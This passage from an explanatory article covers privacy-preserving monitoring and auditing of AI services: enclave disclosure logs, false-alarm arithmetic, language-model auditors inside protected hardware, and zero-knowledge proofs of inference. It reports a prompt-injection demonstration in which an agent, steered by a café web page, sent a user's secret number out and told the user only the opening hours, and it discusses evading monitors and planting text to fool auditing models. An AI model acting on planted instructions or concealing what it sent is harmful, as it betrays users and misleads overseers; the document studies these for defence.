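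Their design also lets the developer read the questions and answers, so the hospital would need to combine it with the private processing described in earlier sections. A company monitoring for cyberattacks has good reason not to publish its filter. It could let an auditor inspect the filter in confidence and publish the measurement of the approved version. Customers could then check that the approved filter was running without learning how to evade it. However, the auditor would have to approve every update, and a filter that tracks new attacks needs frequent updates.

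### A record of everything that leaves

Even with proof that the filter ran, the hospital can't tell what information the service sent out. Shiina and colleagues published a system to address this, CORDE, in November 2026. Under a rule they call "confine or declare", a user's data stays inside the enclave unless the software first records exactly what it is about to send, to whom and why, in a log the user can read.

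Suppose the hospital's assistant needs to search the web for a drug interaction. The software first sends a copy of the query to a log that runs in a separate enclave, and it sends the query itself only after the log confirms that it has stored the entry. The same rule applies to anything the software sends to the operator, including a safety alert. To enforce the rule, the programmers put users' data in special wrappers, and an automatic checker rejects code that would send data out without a log entry.

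The operator runs the log, so CORDE also has to stop the operator from hiding entries. The log numbers each user's entries from 1. When the hospital asks for its records, it sends a fresh random number, and the log signs this together with the number of the hospital's latest entry. If the latest is number 40, the hospital's software looks for all 40 and reports an error if any is missing or altered. The operator might also keep two logs, writing to one and showing the hospital the other. To prevent this, each log has its own signing key. The enclave that runs the model reports which log it uses, and the hospital accepts only entries from that log.

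Together, these checks guarantee that if the hospital asks for its full record and the check succeeds, the record includes everything the service has sent out about the hospital. The operator can still withhold the record or lose it in a crash, but the hospital would notice.

CORDE does not prevent leaks. In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the number to another address. The agent sent it and told the user only the café's opening time, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the number.

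Shiina and colleagues measured the delay from logging on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark that imitates services such as Amazon and Spotify. An average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 seconds with it, 0.44% longer. The percentage is low partly because the tasks were long. Each entry took about 43 milliseconds, so a quick search would slow down by a larger percentage, though few doctors would notice the delay. All 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry in the log.

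The guarantee depends on the enclaves, so memory attacks that work on other enclaves could break it. Someone also has to review the code, including the program that runs the model, which the automatic checker does not cover. CORDE does not address leaks through timing and cannot control what a recipient does with the data.

It also assumes that the operator will not cheat in ways that leave evidence. An operator could log a disclosure in a code that only it can read. Shiina and colleagues expect the fear of discovery to prevent this, which is reasonable if the company has a reputation to lose and someone reads the log. The AppWorld tasks averaged 18.5 log entries each, so a hospital that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would collect about 18,500 entries.

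An auditor could do that reading. The hospital can hand over its entries, and the auditor can verify them with the log's public key. If OpenAI's safety signals went through such a log, the auditor could see every signal about the hospital and add up how much they reveal. But attackers could also read the entries for their own accounts and learn which requests had set off the monitor.

### Ten thousand false alarms

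Any monitor will sometimes flag innocent people, and when harmful conversations are rare, most of its flags will be wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented, and this monitor is much better than Llama Guard 3 was in the experiments above.

The monitor flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones (0.1%), so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

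Someone then has to find the 95 real cases among roughly 10,100 flags. Reading the flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 100 people a full working day, every day. A company could hire that many, as OpenAI has hired contractors to read ChatGPT conversations for other reasons, but these schemes are meant to keep such readers out.

Anthropic leaves the review of flagged conversations to its customers. It acknowledges that human review still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, and says that many customers want their own staff to do it. If 10,000 false alarms a day are spread over 2,000 businesses, each business has five to review. A hospital is also better at sorting its own flags, because it knows that the person asking about lethal doses is its toxicologist. But it cannot see other customers' conversations, so if a thief spreads an attack over the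 stolen accounts of three hospitals, each may dismiss its own small part. This arrangement also lets a customer who misuses the system review the flags on its own conversations.

OpenAI receives a category and a severity, which may look the same for a real attack and a false alarm. If it suspended every flagged account in the example, about 99% of the suspensions would be mistakes. It could wait for several signals from the same account, but that would give attackers more time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the August announcement gave few details about how OpenAI would handle false alarms. OpenAI's appeals process also burdens innocent users, since a hospital might have to show OpenAI its patients' notes to prove it did nothing wrong. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, lists appeals,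 security incidents and software updates among the challenges of private monitoring.

Another model could do the sorting inside an enclave. In CORDE's café demonstration, a second agent read the stored conversation there and explained the leak to the operator without revealing the secret number. Researchers have also proposed an "auditor in a box" that would review appeals in a similar way.

Suppose a second model checked the flags, again caught 95% of the real cases, and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones. About 90 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, few enough for a small team to handle. But this works only if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and both are likely to wrongly flag a toxicologist's question about lethal doses.

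## Can a language model do the auditing inside protected hardware?

If a second model can sort a monitor's flags inside an enclave, a model could also do the auditor's reading there. It would read every conversation between the hospital's doctors and the assistant, which no outsider is allowed to do. The enclave would release only the answer to a question that everyone had agreed on beforehand, such as whether more than ten replies that week were dangerous.

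*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a model in this way, as a trusted third party to which both sides can show their secrets. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, but the business wants to keep its code secret. The two agree on a model and the exact wording of a question. The model reads the code, and a filter lets out only "YES" or "NO".

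An ordinary program could do part of the hospital's audit, such as counting the replies that mention morphine. It could not easily recognize that a dose was wrong for a patient whose note mentions failing kidneys in its third paragraph. A language model often can, but with a weaker guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues point out that cryptographers can prove their methods correct, whereas nobody can fully prove that a model has correctly answered a question in ordinary language, because such questions have no exact mathematical meaning.

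### A plan that both sides sign

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) describes a prototype built on this idea. It responds to the worry that somebody could change the instructions of monitoring software so that it looks for political opinions instead of talk of biological weapons, and that the people it monitors can't see those instructions.

The remedy is a *plan*, a file that lists the input data, each processing step and the format of the result. Some steps are ordinary code, and others are questions to a named open model, whose weights anyone can download. Both sides sign the plan, and the enclave runs nothing else. According to *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), a short paper on the same protocol, both sides must sign again to change the scope.

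In the hospital's case, the auditor, the AI company and the hospital should all sign. As the assistant answers doctors, the service encrypts each conversation with the enclave's public key. The company stores the encrypted conversations but can't read them, because only the same measured software on the same chip can recover the private key. Rinberg calls this "ZDR-lite" because the conversations still exist, so the company has not achieved zero data retention (ZDR).

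Once a week the auditor submits a question, and a model inside the enclave compares it with the plan. The model would approve "How many replies recommended a dose that the patient's notes rule out?" but reject "Which doctors asked about abortion?" The enclave never runs a rejected question. If a question is approved, the main model reads the conversations and marks each reply as dangerous or not. Ordinary code then counts the dangerous replies and releases the result in the agreed form, such as "yes" if there are more than ten.

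The limit on the output is much stronger than the check that a question is in scope. The output filter is fixed code, so if it allows only one yes or no, nothing else gets through it even if the model misbehaves. The scope check depends on how a model interprets the question, so a cleverly worded one might get past it. The parties can avoid that risk by signing the exact questions in advance, but then they have to negotiate again whenever the auditor thinks of a new one.

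Language models' mistakes are also a good reason to leave the counting to code. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, to check whether each of 1,000 small networks was coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time. The researchers noticed that models wrote correct code for the check more often than they did the check correctly themselves.

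Rinberg's demonstration uses a simpler question. A user uploads her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The prototype runs on real protected hardware, but it tests the procedure more than the security, because anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and nobody with a motive to break it has tried.

### Appeals inside the enclave

The enclave might report a tenfold overdose when the reply was correct. Rinberg argues that for every false alarm, some fact exists that would disprove it, and that the accused party has a strong motive to produce that fact. The design accepts two kinds of evidence, and the enclave examines both without showing the data to the other side.

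One is a small correction to the data. If a note gave a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 7 kilograms, a normal dose would look ten times too high, so the hospital could correct the weight and the enclave would run the check again. The other is a further question that both sides accept as fair, such as whether the conversation was a training exercise with an invented patient.

A dishonest party might keep making small changes until the flag disappeared. The enclave therefore records every appeal in a public ledger, including the failures. Someone trying to get past the check this way would have a long record of rejections, unlike an honest party, whose record would show an occasional successful correction.

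This works less well for the hospital than for the cases Rinberg had in mind. The flag is against the AI company, which can't read the notes and so wouldn't know which fact might clear it. The hospital would have to appeal on the company's behalf and has less reason to do so. Rinberg also suggests that a good appeals process lets a monitor be more sensitive, since people can correct its false alarms. But somebody has to prepare each appeal, which is a lot of work if there are thousands of alarms a day.

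The ledger can leak information. When an appeal succeeds, a model in the enclave writes a public summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Five words, each chosen from a thousand common ones, can carry about 50 bits of information, far more than the yes or no that the output filter controls. Choosing the summary from a short fixed list of reasons would mostly solve this.

### What an output limit guarantees

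Rinberg suggests that an outside evaluator could spend time inside an AI company, work out which questions matter, and leave behind an enclave that answers one of them with a single bit, a yes or no, each week. The evaluator would return regularly to check that the company had not disconnected the enclave and to look for new questions.

A limit of one bit a week protects very well against bulk copying. However badly the model behaves, it can release only 52 bits a year, so copying a 500-character passage from a patient's note, which is 4,000 bits, would take 77 years.

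It is much weaker against a pointed question. A well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve a group of people, and 33 halvings can single out one person among eight billion, because 2 to the 33rd power is about 8.6 billion. A year of weekly answers could therefore identify anyone alive and leave 19 answers to ask about them. For a hospital with 100,000 patients, 17 answers would be enough to identify one. Someone who already has a patient in mind needs only one answer to learn whether that patient takes HIV medicine.

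So the parties have to control the questions as well as the size of the answers. It is fairly safe to ask whether the assistant gave more than ten dangerous replies across the whole hospital, because one patient's conversation rarely changes the answer. The plan should also fix when the answer comes out, because an enclave that replied sooner when it found nothing would reveal more than its one bit. An enclave that could return an error message would also reveal more. The limit has to apply to everyone who asks, combined, since ten auditors with one bit a week each could pool 520 bits a year.

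### A strong model and a simulated enclave

The audit is only as reliable as the model's judgement. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) of ARIA, a British government research agency, tested that judgement on the code released with 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret.

In this system, the outside party's own model breaks a broad question into simple ones and sends them to the auditing model, which searches the owner's files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. With four possible answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so a budget of 40 questions limits the leak to 80 bits, too few to copy out a 256-bit encryption key. Seven of the 21 audits used more than 40 questions in total. The longest used 54, which raises its limit to 108 bits.

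Each audit covered five broad questions and took between 20 and 85 minutes. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented what its paper described and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from that code. The system's answer was yes in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron judged the other five answers correct after examining them. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, all 42 answers were no.

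The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the papers should not have affected these answers, since none depends on the paper, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron gives a figure below 20%, which matches these counts only if the total includes the two questions about the paper, and says the changed answers seemed to be borderline cases.

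Rowstron also gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the same files, and it disagreed with 11 of the auditing model's answers. In one case, the auditing model had reported insecure home-made cryptography that the tool couldn't find. In another, it had called a codebase complete although the source files were empty shells. The tool ran on the same model as the auditor, so its agreement on the other answers is weak evidence that they were right.

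Judging whether medical advice is dangerous is more like judging whether code is good than checking whether code matches a paper. A hospital that received a single yes or no would not know that the answer might have been different on another run. The plan could have the enclave judge each doubtful reply several times and release only the majority verdict, which would take more computing but release no extra bits.

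The experiment provides little evidence about secrecy. The auditing model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, so Google received parts of the code. Rowstron expects AI companies to offer their best models inside enclaves eventually, which would remove most of this problem. Rowstron also had to simulate the enclave because the processor lacked the necessary hardware.

Having a model read secret code could be useful in double-blind tests, where nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that ran Gemini. Shumailov and colleagues suggest letting a public model read such code inside the enclave and report whether the code breaks the users' rules. They call the result a "soft guarantee", which seems right given how often the answers about code quality changed.

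### Small models in a real enclave

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, made the opposite compromise. They used a real Intel TDX enclave with an H100 GPU, but the main model and its helpers had to fit on that one GPU, so the main models (Ministral-8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

These models answered in free text, so they could repeat a secret in their answers, and an enclave does not prevent that. Duddu and He therefore trained each model to resist questions designed to extract protected details. They also had another model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite it if it revealed any.

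Tests of the system used public texts in which software had marked the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers to protect. The table gives the range across the three models. A score of 1 means every answer matched the correct one. Paraphrasing a protected detail counts as a leak.

| Task | Score without defences | Score with defences | Hostile questions that caused a leak, without defences | With defences |
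|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a private document | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Finding what several private collections have in common | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Answering questions from a private database | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

The defences reduced accuracy only slightly, except that Gemma's score on the second task fell from 0.78 to 0.64, but they added much more time. In the document task, a model took two or three seconds to answer, the check took another 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite took 29.4 more. At about 11 seconds for each answer and its check, 10,000 answers would take one GPU 31 hours, although batching would shorten that. Signing the attestations added less than 0.2% to the time.

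The remaining leaks still matter, because an attacker who can ask a hundred questions might extract two or three secrets. Duddu and He also warn that the true rate may be higher, because details the marking software missed were never counted as leaks. The software did not mark diagnoses. One copy of Qwen3-8B checked the answers and another judged whether they leaked secrets by paraphrase, so the judge may have missed the same leaks as the checker. A simple search for exact matches avoids this problem, and it also found leaks in no more than 4% of hostile questions.

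Free text would suit an auditor who needs to know why the replies were dangerous, but an auditor who only needs a weekly total has no reason to accept its risk.

### Can the audited party fool the model?

Prompt injection is a threat here too, because the auditing model reads text that the audited party may have written. The danger is greater than usual for the hospital because the AI company's assistant writes half of every conversation. A dishonest company could train the assistant to phrase its replies so that the auditing model is less likely to flag problems.

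An open model is easier to fool with planted text because anyone can download a copy and experiment in private until something works, as Shumailov and colleagues warned. Rinberg accepts this as a major difficulty and proposes two defences. The enclave could choose at random from several approved models, so that planted text would have to fool all of them. Each side could also put its own secret detector in front of the model. The detector would be allowed to read the data but release only a tiny signal. Random choice helps less if the models share weaknesses, and Rinberg reports no test of either defence.

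*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adds a screening step before the model reads anything. Software removes invisible characters, hidden text and other material a human reader wouldn't see, then records what it found. The software also keeps hashes of the original and cleaned versions so that an auditor can check that nobody used the cleaning to drop inconvenient passages. This is useful for documents that people upload, but it would do less against the assistant's replies, where the persuasive wording could be in plain view.

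Rowstron concedes that nothing in *Agentic Witnessing* stops the auditing model from reading planted instructions. The system instead keeps evidence of them. Before the audit, the owner must commit to a hash of every file. During the audit, both sides sign a running record of everything the model reads, so an owner who plants instructions leaves signed proof. But the enclave encrypts the detailed record so that only the owner can open it, and the outside party would need the owner's cooperation or a court order to see the proof. The record could deter a company that expects to face a court, but someone would first have to suspect the company of planting instructions.

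The audited party couldn't download a closed model to practise against it in private. The grant paper favours a closed model for its own setting, because applicants who knew the model and its scoring rules would write their applications to suit it. An attestation can confirm that the approved closed model ran, but not that the model is honest, and the side that didn't supply it can't study it.

A language model used as an auditor could leak information through its verdicts. For example, the auditor could supply a model that raises a false alarm whenever it sees signs of a particular trade secret. The alarm might be overturned on appeal, but the auditor would already know that the model had seen those signs. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) studied this threat in a system that certifies facts about people from their private records. They found that restricting the permitted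 answers substantially limited what a specially trained model could leak.

A rigged closed model that can output only one bit a week can do limited damage to secrecy, though it could still give false verdicts. A panel of five closed models from different suppliers, deciding by majority, would make both kinds of cheating harder because three suppliers would have to collude. This is probably the best answer to the dilemma between open and closed models, but it would be expensive, and all five suppliers would have to trust the enclave with their weights.

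### Giving the model enough to judge by

The audited party could also supply false data. In Breckenridge and colleagues' system, the enclave collects the records itself from a bank, shop or hospital website and certifies where they came from. The hospital's auditor could likewise have the enclave fetch conversations from the hospital's own copy, so that the AI company couldn't edit them first. Neither arrangement shows what the company does outside the conversations it covers.

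Genuine records can mislead too. Breckenridge and colleagues tested a certificate of expertise in a type of product, based on real Amazon purchase histories. They found that spending a modest amount on well-chosen purchases noticeably changed the score.

Even with genuine data, the model may lack facts it needs. Rinberg gives the example of working out how a company's computers divide up their work, which might depend on information that nobody put in the enclave. The right dose of a painkiller can depend on the patient's weight and latest blood test, and the doctor may have mentioned neither to the assistant. The hospital could give the enclave access to the full patient record, but a break-in would then expose more private data.

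A valid attestation doesn't show that the model's judgement is any good, just as it doesn't show that a test is well written. The auditor should therefore first try the model on invented cases that doctors have already marked, and publish how often it misses a dangerous reply and how often it flags a safe one.

Those error rates determine whether the weekly bit is useful. Suppose 12 of the week's 10,000 replies are dangerous, and the model catches all of them but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It would flag about 112 replies in total, so an enclave that reported whether the total was above ten would output "yes" every week. Raising the threshold would not help much, because doubling the number of dangerous replies would raise the total only to about 124, and the number of false alarms would often vary by ten through chance alone.

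## What can cryptography do without trusted hardware?

Enclaves protect the hospital's notes only while the secrets inside the chips stay hidden, and a $159 circuit board can be enough to defeat them. Cryptographers have three methods that work on ordinary computers. Secure multi-party computation splits data between several computers so that no single computer can read it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't decrypt. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computer did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs.

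*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidentiality (keeping data secret) from integrity (ensuring that nobody has tampered with the computation). A method can supply one without the other. Homomorphic encryption hides the data from the AI company but doesn't show which model the company ran. A zero-knowledge proof shows which model produced the reply, but the company still reads the data.

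### Splitting a secret between computers

Suppose three hospitals use the same assistant and want to tell an auditor how many dangerous replies they received in total, without revealing their individual counts. The counts are 12, 7 and 5. Each hospital splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the count when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

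| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's count | 61 | 88 | 63 | 212 | 12 |
| Hospital B's count | 35 | 20 | 52 | 107 | 07 |
| Hospital C's count | 90 | 47 | 68 | 205 | 05 |
| Total each hospital publishes | 86 | 55 | 83 | 224 | 24 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and publishes the last two digits. Adding those three numbers and again keeping the last two digits gives the total, 24. Even if B and C compared their shares of A's count, 88 and 63, they couldn't work out the count, because the missing share could be anything. But once they know the total, they can subtract their own counts and learn that A had 12. Any method that tells them the total would let them do this.

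Addition is easy because each hospital can do it alone. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) explains that the computers must communicate to multiply two secret numbers, because the product mixes shares held by different computers. A language model multiplies secret numbers in every layer, so the computers would exchange messages throughout each reply. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies this communication as a large part of the method's overhead.

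To run the hospital's assistant this way, the AI company would split its weights and the hospital would split its notes among computers run by separate organisations. Some protocols protect the data and detect cheating as long as at least one of these organisations is honest, while faster ones need most of them to be honest. The hospital would no longer have to trust a chip maker, but it would have to trust the organisations not to collude. Adding organisations makes collusion harder, but Lycklama and colleagues warn that it also slows the method down badly.

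### Computing on encrypted notes

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital needs only one computer, the company's, and keeps the key. In a toy version for addition, the hospital hides the numbers 12 and 7 by adding 5,000 to one and 3,000 to the other, then sends 5,012 and 3,007. The company adds them and returns 8,019. The hospital subtracts 8,000 and gets 19, which the company never saw.

Real schemes can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, which is enough in principle to run a language model. But the encrypted numbers are much larger than the originals, each step takes much longer, and the company has to replace some of the model's functions with approximations. Researchers have run language models under homomorphic encryption and under multi-party computation, but both methods are better suited to small calculations, such as the hospitals' total, than to a large assistant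 answering doctors all day.

Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove which model the company ran. The company could run a cheaper model on the encrypted notes, and the hospital would decrypt a fluent answer without knowing about the switch. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* argues that a service that already hides its customers' data with one of these methods can add a check on the model with little overhead.

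This encryption also makes monitoring harder. The company could run a safety filter on the encrypted conversation, but only the hospital could decrypt the result, so an auditor would depend on the hospital to share it.

### Proving which model answered

With zero-knowledge proofs, the company publishes a commitment to the assistant's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone who has the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

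Random numbers make checking the calculations much quicker than running the model. Suppose the company multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and sends the result. Repeating this would take about 69 billion individual multiplications. The checker can instead multiply all three tables by one random column of numbers and see whether the results agree, which takes about 50 million. A wrong table would almost certainly fail, because the company couldn't know the random numbers when it calculated the table.

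Modern proof systems extend this idea to a model's whole chain of calculations. They get the random numbers from a hash of everything the company has committed to so far, so the company can't choose them and anyone can check the proof later. For steps that are awkward to express as multiplication, the company proves that each result appears in a fixed table. *Sable*, a system from November 2026, uses a table with about 67 million rows.

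These proofs used to be far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports tests in which even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, took about 104 seconds for 16 tokens on ordinary processors running 32 threads.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with academic and industry partners. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) states that its purpose is to let users detect when a routing service substitutes another model or an attacker tampers with the replies. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second from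 the same model, more than 5,000 times as fast if the hardware was similar.

The table compares FlashProve with Sable, using figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used for each token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
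| Hardware | One H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times, per GPU | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
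| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Part of the reply covered | One token by default | Every token, and where the reply stops |

Sable's overhead looks lower partly because Solberg compares it with a purpose-built program for running the model. That program takes 2.7 times as long as a standard 8-bit one to process long prompts, so Sable's overhead would probably exceed 100 times if compared with the standard program. Sable also suits only models whose weights are already public, since about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. The company Attestable reports between 53 and 77 tokens a second with a different model but hasn't published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results and ran them on a single H100.

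### The price of an exact answer

A proof needs every calculation to have one exact result. Normal models use rounded decimals, and their results can change slightly with the order in which a GPU adds numbers. A slight change can alter one token, which can then change the rest of the reply. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

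To use either system fully, the AI company would have to give doctors the whole-number version, which is a little less accurate. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original. Two common ways of compressing the model to 8 bits lowered the score by at most 0.2 points. For FlashProve, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from the normal model with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's first choice of token all the way through. A mismatch like this doesn't mean anyone swapped the model.

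Enclaves are far cheaper than cryptographic proofs. Solberg estimates that generating a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Running the model on that request would cost about 0.14 cents at the same rates. An enclave that slowed the GPU by 5%, the upper figure that Trask and colleagues cite, would add about 0.007 cents, so the proof costs 800 to 1,000 times as much as the enclave's extra work. But a proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker, and it can't be forged with a stolen enclave signing key.

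The customer still has to trust the software that checks the proof. The FlashProve team used Lean, a system for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. It also wrote a slow checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast everyday checker on every test. But Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match. The time the company takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights.

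### Proving only a sample

An operator can save time by proving only randomly chosen parts of a calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to all the intermediate results and then reveals a few that the customer picks. On Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with the older system zkLLM took 388.3 seconds. Each check shows the customer some of the model's weights, so an operator that keeps its model secret would not accept this method.

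*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a design that is meant to check the normal model, including its rounding, while keeping the weights hidden. While the model runs, software records its intermediate results. Afterwards, the company proves that randomly chosen steps are correct to within normal rounding error. The design also commits the company to its system prompts.

Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in a reply, and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch crude shortcuts, such as sending the whole request to a smaller model. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. Even with fewer than 315 samples, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has yet to prove that this faster version of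 the system hides everything it should.

### Receipts for a later audit

A proof attached to a reply helps if someone doubts the reply immediately. Often nobody notices harm for months, and by then the company may have changed the model or lost the training data. Lycklama and colleagues designed the Arc system for such late audits.

Suppose several hospitals pool their records to train a model that predicts which patients will react badly to a painkiller. A patient is harmed, and the patient's hospital wants to know whether faulty training records caused the prediction. With ordinary multi-party computation, the parties could jointly analyse the model and records without revealing them to one another. But a hospital that had supplied faulty records could quietly submit corrected ones to the audit, and the company providing the model could submit a better one. The analysis would then run correctly,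 but not on the records and model that produced the prediction.

Arc prevents this with receipts. Before training, each hospital commits to its records, and the computers that do the training check that the records they receive match. After training, the computers commit to the finished model and to the random numbers they used, because someone who could choose those numbers could influence the result. They then sign a list of all the commitments. If one company trains the model on readable data instead, it has to supply a proof of training, because its own signature isn't enough. The hospitals check that their commitments are on the list and sign it too. The company receives the model with this training receipt.

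When a doctor asks for a prediction, the computers first check the model against its commitment. They then commit to the patient's details and the prediction. They add these commitments to the receipt, along with either a joint signature or a proof that the committed model made the prediction. The company also signs. The doctor's hospital checks everything and keeps the details, the prediction and the receipt. Nobody else has to store anything new for each patient, so the system can handle many users.

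To start an audit, the hospital broadcasts the receipt and picks a question from an approved list. It might ask which training records influenced the prediction most, or whether the prediction would change if the patient were a man. The hospital, the company and the owners of the training data then split their inputs between several audit computers, which compare each input with its commitment. If one doesn't match, the computers stop and identify a party at fault. This check prevents the hospital from auditing a prediction it never received and the company from substituting another model. If everything matches, the computers compute the answer, which only the hospital sees. An independent auditor could run one of these computers without being able to read anything on it.

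The main technical difficulty was checking that the inputs matched their commitments. An ordinary hash is quick to compute on one computer but very slow when several compute it together on secret shares, because many of its steps require them to exchange messages. Lycklama and colleagues replaced the hash with a check that needs few such steps. In their 2024 measurements, it was up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods, with commitments up to a million times smaller.

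Since then, Lycklama and several of the same colleagues have published *Artemis* (2025), on efficient proofs about committed models. *Maverick* (2026), a design for private and verifiable language models, cites it. Arc can use any proof that a model produced a prediction, so systems like FlashProve could supply these proofs, which were impractical for large models in 2024.

Proofs of training have improved too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took a further 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. These times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, a tiny part of what a language model trains on.

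The audit is still the slow part for a large language model, because the company has to split the whole model between the audit computers. For Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights, each computer would receive at least 200 gigabytes before it could start. Arc also can't verify that the original records were true, so a hospital that submitted false ones before training would pass every check.

### What a valid proof leaves open

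A proof that the committed model produced a reply doesn't show that the reply was good advice. If the model recommends ten times the right dose, the proof is still valid. Each proof also covers only one reply, so the company could prove every reply it sends to the auditor and use another model for everyone else.

Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short, which can matter a lot to a patient. Suppose the assistant wrote "Give 10 milligrams, but not if the kidneys are failing" and someone removed everything after "milligrams". The remaining words would still pass. Sable's proof includes the point where the model stopped, so it would catch the cut. FlashProve also checks only one token per request by default, though an option that checks the whole reply by a looser standard was about as fast in tests.

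Song's proof shows that the company has a record of a calculation that follows the rules, but it doesn't show which machine did the work, when it did it, or whether information from outside, such as a patient's test results, was correct.

An auditor also can't check a proof without the question and the reply, which contain the patient's notes. The hospital could check its own proofs and tell the auditor how many failed. The auditor would have to trust the hospital's count, which seems reasonable when the company is the one under suspicion. With FlashProve, 10,000 proofs a week would come to about 190 gigabytes. Each proof takes 21 seconds to check, so a machine with 24 threads could check them all in under three hours if each thread handled a separate proof.

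Even so, proving which version of a model is running would help an auditor who has already tested one version. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants gave this use considerable attention because it seems achievable with current methods and because developers also want it to guard against tampering by their own staff.

### Combining proofs with enclaves

An enclave could hide the hospital's notes while proofs check a small sample of the replies. If someone stole the enclave's signing key, the notes might leak, but the proofs would still show whether the committed model had written the sampled replies.

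Proving one reply in 1,000 with FlashProve would add about 7% to 9% to the GPU time on average. A service with 10,000 replies a week would prove ten of them. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for a third of its replies, checking ten at random would have about a 98% chance of catching it in a given week. The chance would fall below 10% if it did so for only one reply in a hundred.

The auditor would have to choose which replies to check after the company had sent them. Otherwise, the company could use the right model only for those replies. Someone would have to keep the conversations until then. If the hospital kept them and sent back the chosen ones, the company wouldn't need to store any. The program that creates the proofs reads the notes, so it would have to run in an enclave too. The assistant would also have to be the whole-number version, and FlashProve's limit of 1,024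 tokens would rule out many long patient records.

Bing and colleagues' INTCC system already combines an enclave with zero-knowledge proofs for data analysis.

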